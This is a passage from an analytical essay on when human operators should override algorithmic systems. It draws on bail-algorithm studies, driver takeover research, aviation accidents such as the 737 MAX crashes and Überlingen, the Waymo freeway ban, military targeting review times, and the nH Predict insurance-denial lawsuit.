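The volume of reminders seems to reduce acceptance more than familiarity with them does. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York for three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders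 didn't decline over the following months. The data are old and the clinicians compared may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that designers should remove repeats before trying to make warnings look new.

Other evidence on false alarms is less uniform. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some hospitals, nurses deliberately switched alarms off. Among drivers, though, some simulator studies have found similar compliance at different rates of false alarm, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

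One remedy is to rank warnings by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where a review system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions with "mandatory" alerts, 54.2% of those with "warnings" and only 0.99% of those with "reminders". The ranking clearly directed attention to the top level, but these rates don't show that staff judged those cases well, since a mandatory alert may have left them little choice. So few of the 52,146 reminders led to an interception that the hospital might lose nothing by removing most of them.

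### Outcomes that nobody observes

To count harmful overrides outside a laboratory, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. If a judge releases an arrested person on bail, researchers can later check whether he missed a court date or was arrested again, but if she detains him until trial, they never learn what he would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, and employers also face it with applicants they reject.

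A judge may detain someone for a reason that isn't in the record, such as a threat to a witness, so researchers can't safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers need this assumption, among others, to get a single estimate. Without it, they can pin down only a range of answers, and only for some ways of counting costs.

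Chance can help where courts assign cases more or less at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Take everyone with a risk score at or below some cutoff. Some judges release 85% of them and others 95%, although each judge sees a similar mix of people. By plotting each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those she releases, and extending the line to a release rate of 100%, the researchers estimated how the whole group would have behaved. That is also the result the algorithm would get if it released everyone up to that cutoff. They repeated this for other cutoffs and compared each judge with the algorithm:

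*ΔM = M_judge − M_algorithm*

Both terms are misconduct rates among released people. The comparison assumes that the algorithm releases the same share of defendants as the judge, so a judge doesn't look bad just for being lenient. A positive *ΔM* means that she chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. When the researchers instead assumed that none of the detained people would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

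A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which a judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases and decided the rest without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge releases 700 of them. Without the recommendation, 100 of the released people offend, and with it only 80 do. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have offended if released, so the recommendation must have led the judge to detain about 20 more of those people. Since she released 700 in both groups, she also released about 20 more people who would not have offended. Nobody knows how many people she wrongly detained in either group, but the difference between the groups shows whether the recommendation helped.

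### How judges, managers and doctors do

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release someone and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they report the same split in the published version of the paper. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

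The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. So releasing everyone would have lowered the rate but increased the total number of offences and missed court dates.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for people with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict risk. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other people with low scores. Years of experience made no detectable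 difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to suggest the opposite. In its interim data on 1,891 cases, the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations about 76% of the time when the judge could see them and 70% when the judge couldn't. Following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who posed no risk.

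The two results are compatible because an algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge didn't see the algorithm's advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail about 37% of the time and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Much of the algorithm's disadvantage may have come from this harsher threshold. The mid-Atlantic study removed that difference by holding the release rate constant, so it tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked people better by risk.

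Evidence from hiring is thinner. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Occasional overrides may still have been good decisions. In medicine, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that doctors' departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat were mostly unjustified. Yet Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

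Operators may make some bad overrides to protect themselves rather than through poor judgement. The rule at the start of this section counts harm to everyone, but a judge may worry most about being blamed for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

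### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume, against the evidence, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

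An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving that person real discretion goes further, but people tend to use discretion badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release people. Rules on meaningful oversight typically require that the operator be able to disagree with the system, but Green points out that the judges who made these overrides already had that ability.

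His second objection is that such policies do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would still allow both algorithms and human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

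A first reply is that some people override well. Green himself mentions the Allegheny hotline workers, and one judge in ten in the bail study beat the algorithm. An agency might give such people more discretion, but it would have trouble finding them. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones, even though judges averaged hundreds of cases each. Training looks more practical, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting bail, as the better ones do.

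Errors also differ in kind, so counting them can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's simulation of a sentencing tool in Virginia. If judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep low-risk people out of prison, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. Whether the judges' overrides did harm depends on how one weighs a year in prison against a crime. This objection applies less to the bail study, which compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

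Accuracy figures also don't measure fairness. An official may be right to ignore a fraud flag that relied on nationality, but if the claimant did commit fraud, the override will count as harmful in the statistics. In the bail study, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among people who posed the same risk. Discretion can also make a system less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research from Kentucky, where judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, but also from Allegheny County, where workers reduced the gap between Black and white children that the score alone would have caused.

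I think these replies show that Green's evidence doesn't count against every override, but they don't weaken his demand for proof. Most of that evidence concerns people with a general freedom to disagree, few of whom had a specific warning that an output might be wrong. Overrides based on such warnings, or defeaters, might do better, and an agency could find out by running a trial with planted errors before it adopts a system. Without a trial, it may not know how people will respond to the system. A 2019 outside audit of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool included projections that assumed judges would always follow it, but Pruss later interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it.

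### Spending a limited number of overrides

An office that needs 62.5 hours to review 1,250 warnings but has only 20 hours to spare can review just 400 of them. It may also limit the number of overrides, or run out of something they require, such as places in a shelter. Using an override then also means the operator can't use it on a later case that needs it more.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how large this cost is. Their caseworker follows a standard rule for allocating housing but may depart from it a fixed number of times. Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the best total result she can expect with *n* cases and *k* overrides left. She should use an override now only if the gain is at least

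*V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

Suppose an operator has two cases left and one override. In each case, there is an even chance that overriding would achieve nothing, and when it does help, the average gain is 10. Keeping the override for the last case then has an expected gain of 5, so she should use it now only for a gain of at least 5.

Her patience should depend on how much the gains vary. If every useful override gains exactly 10, she should take the first one. If nine in ten gain 2 and the tenth gains 82, the average is still 10, but she should let the small gains pass and wait for a household in real danger. Pokharel and colleagues prove that measuring the gains in different units, or making them all ten times as large, wouldn't change how often she should override.

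They compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had just opened, as the model predicts. They also departed from the usual pattern most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and the timing of new cases could explain that. The model leaves out harmful overrides because it assumes the caseworker always knows how much she would gain. A real operator would have to increase *T* in the single-decision rule by the value of keeping the override, and still allow for the chance that she is wrong.

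A fixed quota also works badly when errors come in clusters. If a software fault like the one in Allegheny County corrupted a week of scores, workers with a weekly limit might run out of overrides early in the week.

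## How can an operator object when there are only seconds?

An official who doubts a fraud flag can set the file aside until she has checked it, but a driver whose car is steering itself towards a motorcyclist may have only a second or two. In that time, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the car is doing, decide whether to intervene and then turn the wheel. Even an accurate defeater may come too late if it reaches her halfway through these steps.

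### How long does a driver need?

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is usually the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than about two degrees.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that these averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of the range reflects how urgent the situation was. Drivers in one experiment braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, while those in another had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds.

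Drivers tend to use the time they have. Researchers call the time between the request and the system's limit the time budget. Zhang and colleagues report these averages from an earlier review of 25 studies:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
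| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Seven seconds is a common time budget for distracted drivers to take over, but some of the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed found it too short. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average leave about 6 seconds after the driver has taken over. Allowing a minute isn't necessarily safer, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

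Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who can take several times as long as the rest. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) gives a range of two to 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 76 metres in the average 2.72 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26.

Most of the variation in drivers' response times seems to come from understanding the situation and deciding what to do. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations. Noticing the request matters too, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Drivers respond more slowly when they are holding a phone or looking away from the road.

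A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving and moderately more crashes. Emergencies probably explain part of this, because they make people react quickly and also cause crashes. But some drivers may have turned the wheel before they understood what was in front of them.

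These figures probably understate how long an objection takes, because in most of these experiments the car alerts the driver that it needs help. A driver who wants to contest what the car is doing often gets no alert, and the car continues doing it.

### Taking turns or steering together

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to divide a task. In traded control they take turns, as when a driver switches on the automation, watches it and takes the wheel back when necessary. In shared control they do the same task at the same time. Haptic shared control does this through touch. For example, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the car's planned path, and the driver feels the force and can follow it or push against it.

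*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that three Delft researchers held for years in front of their students about which is better for cars. Abbink defends shared control for as long as drivers remain responsible for what the car does. He argues that someone who only supervises loses track of the situation, gets out of practice and comes to trust the car too much. A driver who constantly feels what the car is about to do should notice a bad move sooner, and her hands are already in the right place. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Frank Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed silently just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed on the road, while every driver who had been supervising the automation left it.

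De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that the everyday benefits are tiny. In one study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane's centre with haptic guidance and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have cancelled any gain in safety. When a driver tries to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, the driver has to turn the wheel against the system's force.

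His main evidence is an experiment on emergency steering. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, had 48 people drive in a simulator where pedestrians, deer and vehicles suddenly blocked the lane, leaving about one second to avoid them. The automation steered around each obstacle. For a third of the drivers, the steering wheel had no effect during the manoeuvre. The others could resist by turning the wheel against either a strong force or one about a third as strong. On the last drive the automation failed, either by doing nothing or by swerving into oncoming traffic when the lane was clear. The table shows how often drivers crashed.

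| Steering during the manoeuvre | Automation worked | Automation did nothing | Automation swerved wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong force | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak force | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The weak force let drivers correct the automation's mistakes, but also cause crashes it would have avoided. De Winter supposes that the automation works in 99% of emergencies and swerves wrongly in 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, we would expect 10 crashes with the driver disconnected, 55 with the strong force and 228 with the weak one. By the same calculation, the weak force becomes the safest option only if the automation swerves wrongly in more than about 27% of emergencies.

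I don't think this settles the debate. Each failure rate comes from eight people, all told that the automation would always help them. The disconnected drivers couldn't override the car, whereas ordinary traded control lets the driver take over. So the experiment mostly compares drivers who could override the car with drivers who couldn't, in an emergency too short for a startled person to do much. It is better evidence for automatic emergency manoeuvres than for leaving a driver to supervise a car for an hour.

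George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of control more directly in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They asked 24 people to overtake slower traffic in a simulator at 50 km/h. On every automated drive, the car at some point headed for a motorcyclist without warning. With traded control, any firm push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the car gradually took it back after the driver had relaxed for a second. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a longer time to collision than with traded control.

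George and colleagues timed reactions from the first conflict between driver and car in one version and from the change of control in the other, which explains part of the difference in reaction time. The time to collision doesn't depend on that choice. But the participants were young, knew that the car might fail, and drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials, so the study didn't test supervision after months without a failure, when it becomes dangerous. Outside Delft, *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) also found shared control safer and more acceptable for overtaking than conventional driver assistance.

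Petermeijer, the third author of the Delft debate, thinks the answer depends on how predictable the road is. He favours having the driver and car take turns at control where the car can predict when it will reach its limits and can stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. He would keep the driver's hands involved in city traffic, where the car may misread a situation without warning. He also concedes to De Winter that there is little evidence that keeping drivers' hands busy keeps their attention on the road.

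### Is a force on the wheel a defeater?

Suppose the wheel pulls left. The driver learns that the car is steering left before it has moved far, so she still has time to object by using the wheel. But the pull would feel the same whether the car had detected a child on the right or mistaken a tar line for a lane marking. In the probabilistic account, the pull has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives her no reason to think the car is wrong. If she can see a motorcyclist on the left, the motorcyclist is the rebutting defeater.

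The pull can also be evidence against the driver's own plan. If she starts to change lanes and the wheel resists, there may be a car in her blind spot, so she has a reason to look again. Whether she should yield depends on how often the system resists for no good reason.

A force on the steering wheel could become a defeater if its strength depended on how reliable the car was at that moment. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose steering that is stiff when the automation's confidence is high and soft when it is low. Suppose the wheel goes soft in 60% of the cases where the car is about to steer wrongly and in 10% of the others. A soft wheel is then six times as likely when the car is wrong as when it is right, and the driver feels the warning through the hands she will use to correct the steering. The warning undercuts the car's choice but doesn't show her where to steer instead.

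This works only if she can tell a soft wheel from a normal one. De Winter points out that haptic forces can be too faint to feel, for instance when the driver is following the car's planned path exactly. A soft wheel might mean that she is on that path, that the car can no longer detect the road, or that the system has switched off.

Drivers may also read too much into the forces. In George and colleagues' experiment, people felt that the car understood them better when it pushed against them less, even though it followed a prerecorded path and understood nothing about them. A smooth wheel can therefore reassure a driver whether or not it is evidence of anything, much as agreement between two assessments reassured the used-car buyers.

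### Should the person or the machine win?

Aviation has had longer than the car industry to work out who should prevail in a disagreement, and its accidents point in both directions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that on the first, Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A system called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, responded by moving the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times with a switch on his control column, but MCAS started again a few seconds after each correction. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have stopped automatic movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had designed the MAX so that this cutout didn't work while MCAS was operating.

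Calvert and colleagues summarise the causes as faulty sensors, poor design and testing, and pilots who didn't know that the system was installed. The last point fits the first crash better than the second, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash. In that crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew followed the recommended remedy and switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. Their American and French counterparts agreed that it played a central part but thought the report should have said more about how the crew handled the emergency.

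In both aircraft, the pilots noticed the problem and fought it, but they lacked an override that lasted and a quick way to tell which of several alarms mattered. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, and the software now treats a disagreement between them as an undercutting defeater, meaning evidence that the readings may be unreliable. The new MCAS activates only once per event, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column.

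The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 supports the opposite conclusion. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at the same altitude. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, according to the German accident report, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller. The 757's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the first instruction to climb, killing all 71 people on board.

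Here the collision-avoidance system supplied the defeater to a controller's faulty instruction. The controller was handling two workstations alone, with some of his equipment down for maintenance, and did not know what the aircraft systems had advised. The Tupolev crew had no time to find out whether the controller or the system was better informed. The two aircraft's systems had also coordinated their instructions, so either crew could ruin the plan by departing from it. The investigators criticised international rules for being incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

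It is therefore useful for a designer to ask whether the operator or the system is likely to have more information in the last few seconds. The collision-avoidance system measured the other aircraft's position directly and had data on what that aircraft would be told to do. MCAS relied on a single reading, which was wrong. It also matters whether the operator can undo a mistake. A pilot who wrongly overrides the automation at 10,000 metres may have time to reconsider, but one who turns the wrong way just before a collision doesn't.

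Aircraft makers have also disagreed about how firmly to limit what a pilot can do. Most modern Airbus airliners have hard limits. In normal operation, their computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose far enough to stall the wings, however hard she pulls. Boeing gave the 777 soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but she can push harder and continue. As in haptic shared control, the pilot feels resistance and can override it.

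When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the hard limits let the captain pull fully back on his stick without stalling the Airbus, as American investigators noted. That left him free to concentrate on where to land. Three months earlier, a Qantas Airbus had twice pitched sharply downwards off Western Australia because one of its data units was sending false readings to the flight computers. Australian investigators found that the aircraft at first didn't respond when the captain pulled back. More than a hundred people were injured. A hard limit prevents a harmful override only while the computer's estimate of the aircraft's state is correct, so a designer who chooses one needs good independent sensors and a limit that switches off when they disagree.

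### Objecting in advance

When there is no time to object on the spot, an operator may still be able to object in advance by specifying conditions under which the machine must not act. The machine then applies them in milliseconds. If she knows that a drone's camera is unreliable in fog, she can set the software to ground the drone whenever visibility falls below 500 metres. Fog is an undercutting defeater because it gives her reason to doubt what the camera shows.

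Engineers do something similar when they define a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For example, Mercedes-Benz's first system that let drivers take their attention off the road worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, so that it could alert drivers ten seconds before they had to take over. An operator can also mark places as off limits, such as the area around a school or hospital, so that no one has to judge each approach.

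Such a rule needs a safe default action, which for a car is usually slowing down or stopping. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h might signal for the driver's help seven seconds, or 194 metres, before it would reach an obstacle. If it keeps its speed and the driver does nothing, it will crash. If it starts braking gently as it signals, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, it will stop after about 193 metres. The driver then has almost 14 seconds to respond, and if she doesn't, the car stops just short of the obstacle. A designer would want a larger margin and would have to consider the traffic behind, since a stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers have to find another safe default.

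Operators who object in advance, like designers, can't foresee every reason to object. A no-go area drawn in March won't account for a wildfire that starts in August, and one that nobody removes will block a road long after the danger has passed. An advance objection also fails if the machine can't detect that its conditions are met.

### What can a remote assistant do for a robotaxi?

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the company has to provide help from elsewhere. Waymo said in 2024 that a car in a confusing situation can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car's software controls the driving throughout and can reject the suggestion. This resembles the argument systems in which a person contributes a reason and the software works out what follows from it.

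The arrangement suits a car that has stopped in front of a fallen tree, but it is much less useful at speed. On a freeway at 105 km/h, a car travels 29 metres every second, and a worker who has just opened the video needs time to work out what she is looking at. She may also never get the question, because a car that misjudges a situation with high confidence won't send one.

Events in November 2026 show how much depends on the car detecting situations it can't handle. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent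 hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents, and it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second such halt of the year.

Waymo also calculates that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A good overall record can be accurate and still be weak evidence about a rare situation that the cars handle badly, just as a fraud flag can be reliable in general and nearly worthless for seasonal workers. Knowing that a road has a work zone undercuts the usual reasons for trusting the car there.

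The freeway ban is an objection made in advance. It means nobody has to catch the next mistake within seconds, but it also keeps the cars off many miles of road that they drove safely. A narrower rule would close only the stretches with work zones, and would require an up-to-date map of those zones or cars that recognise them reliably. Remote staff could help without having to react quickly. Someone who sees one car enter a work zone may be too late to stop it, but could close that stretch to the cars behind. Kelety doesn't report whether remote staff had any part in the November incidents.

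The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The company has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so someone can again override the car immediately.

### How fast is too fast for a military target?

To know how long the review of a bombing target took, we need to know how many people did it, when they started and what else they had to do. People often look only at the speed of the campaign and infer that nobody can have reviewed the targets properly. Suppose an army uses software to help select targets and strikes 1,000 of them in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams work in parallel around the clock, each has an average of 72 minutes per target. Analysts may also have approved many of the targets weeks earlier.

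A slow rate doesn't prove that the review was careful, either. An officer who handles only ten targets a day might still spend just 30 seconds on each. Even a long review achieves little if everything on the screen comes from the system that proposed the target, because the officer has no independent evidence. If approval was given weeks earlier, civilians may have moved in since, so someone has to look for new defeaters shortly before the strike, when there is the least time to find them.

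Direct accounts of review times are rare and contested. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they were checking for a single rebutting defeater. This check would reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man.

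The cause of a wrong strike is often disputed as well. The software may have misidentified the target, or someone may have fed it old intelligence or ignored a warning that arrived in time. A high rate of strikes makes each of these errors more likely but doesn't show which one happened. Investigators would need a record of what the reviewer saw, when she saw it, and whether she could still have called off the strike.

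## What authority and protection does an operator need?

An operator can have good evidence against an output and still not act on it. In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict had estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on the seventeenth day her insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes described extreme pain and said she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help, according to articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

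Those notes were a strong rebutting defeater. Yet two days before the denial, a medical director at naviHealth, the company behind the algorithm, cited the 16.6 days in concluding that she had recovered enough to leave. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Nobody has publicly explained why the notes didn't change the decision, but STAT later reported what naviHealth's employees risked if they departed from the algorithm.

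### Staying within 1% of the prediction

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients, then predicts a discharge date. According to STAT's award entry, the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and employees who didn't keep close to the projections could lose their jobs.

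Suppose a company applied such a target to an employee with 100 patients, each projected to stay 15 days. The projected total is 1,500 days, and the target lets her approve 15 more. If just three patients need another six days each, she misses the target unless she sends somebody else home early. She may have formal permission to depart from any single prediction, but she can't use it often without missing the target.

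NaviHealth told STAT that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. Patients and families sued NaviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth, in November 2023. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that they cited STAT in alleging that the company disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the model. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Both depend on insurance documents in which UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court may therefore have to decide when a decision counts as a physician's.

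The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this kind of care. It also required documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement.

On 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations again in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). By then, the court had not certified the case as a class action or ruled on whether the algorithm made the decisions. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

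According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, the insurer or a judge reversed 90% of appealed denials. Social media posts that September called this the algorithm's error rate (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). But it doesn't show how often the algorithm is wrong, because few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

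### Is the human decision real?

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) calls a process "quasi-automated" if it formally includes a person who does little more than rubber-stamp the machine's results. He proposes seven criteria for recognising such processes.

| Criterion | Sign that the human decision is only nominal |
|---|---|
| Time | The operator has very little for each case |
| Qualifications | She lacks the skills the task requires |
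| Liability | She faces heavy legal liability if the system fails |
| Support | She gets little help with work that is distressing or needs intense concentration |
| Adaptation | She has to adapt to the system, which nobody designed to serve her |
| Information | She can't see everything relevant to the decision |
| Agency | She lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever does so |

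One of Wagner's examples is an algorithm that picks out airline passengers for police to search. Officers can ignore it in theory, but Wagner thinks that in practice they follow every lead. Police forces also use the searches to check whether the algorithm picks the right people, so an officer who skipped the unlikely ones would spoil the test. Officers also have little time. The EU's border agency estimates that a guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller.

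Two of the criteria need careful interpretation. Heavy liability is a bad sign only when the operator has little control, and a surgeon has plenty of both. Rare disagreement may mean only that the system is good. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions an audit which found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk assessment system in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, a perfect officer would agree with it that often. An auditor could learn more by planting known errors and seeing whether officers correct them.

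An operator can lose the practical ability to override a system even if the formal rules don't change. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice, but their targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

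### What an override costs the operator

An employer can discourage overrides by asking for a written reason for each one and never asking for a reason to agree. The earlier rule for a single override counted harm to everyone. An operator who considers only her own interests would apply it to her own costs and override only if

*p > (c + j) / (b + c)*

*p* is still the chance that the output is wrong, *b* is the trouble she avoids by rejecting a wrong output, *c* is the trouble she gets into by overriding a correct one, and *j* is the effort of justifying an override. If *b* and *c* are both 1, a *j* of 0.5 raises her threshold from 50% to 75%. If her managers also forgive her for accepting the system's mistakes, so that *b* is only 0.2, the threshold rises to 125%, and she would follow the system even if she were certain it was wrong. Most officials also care about the people affected and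 will sometimes override anyway, but doing their job well then leaves them personally worse off.

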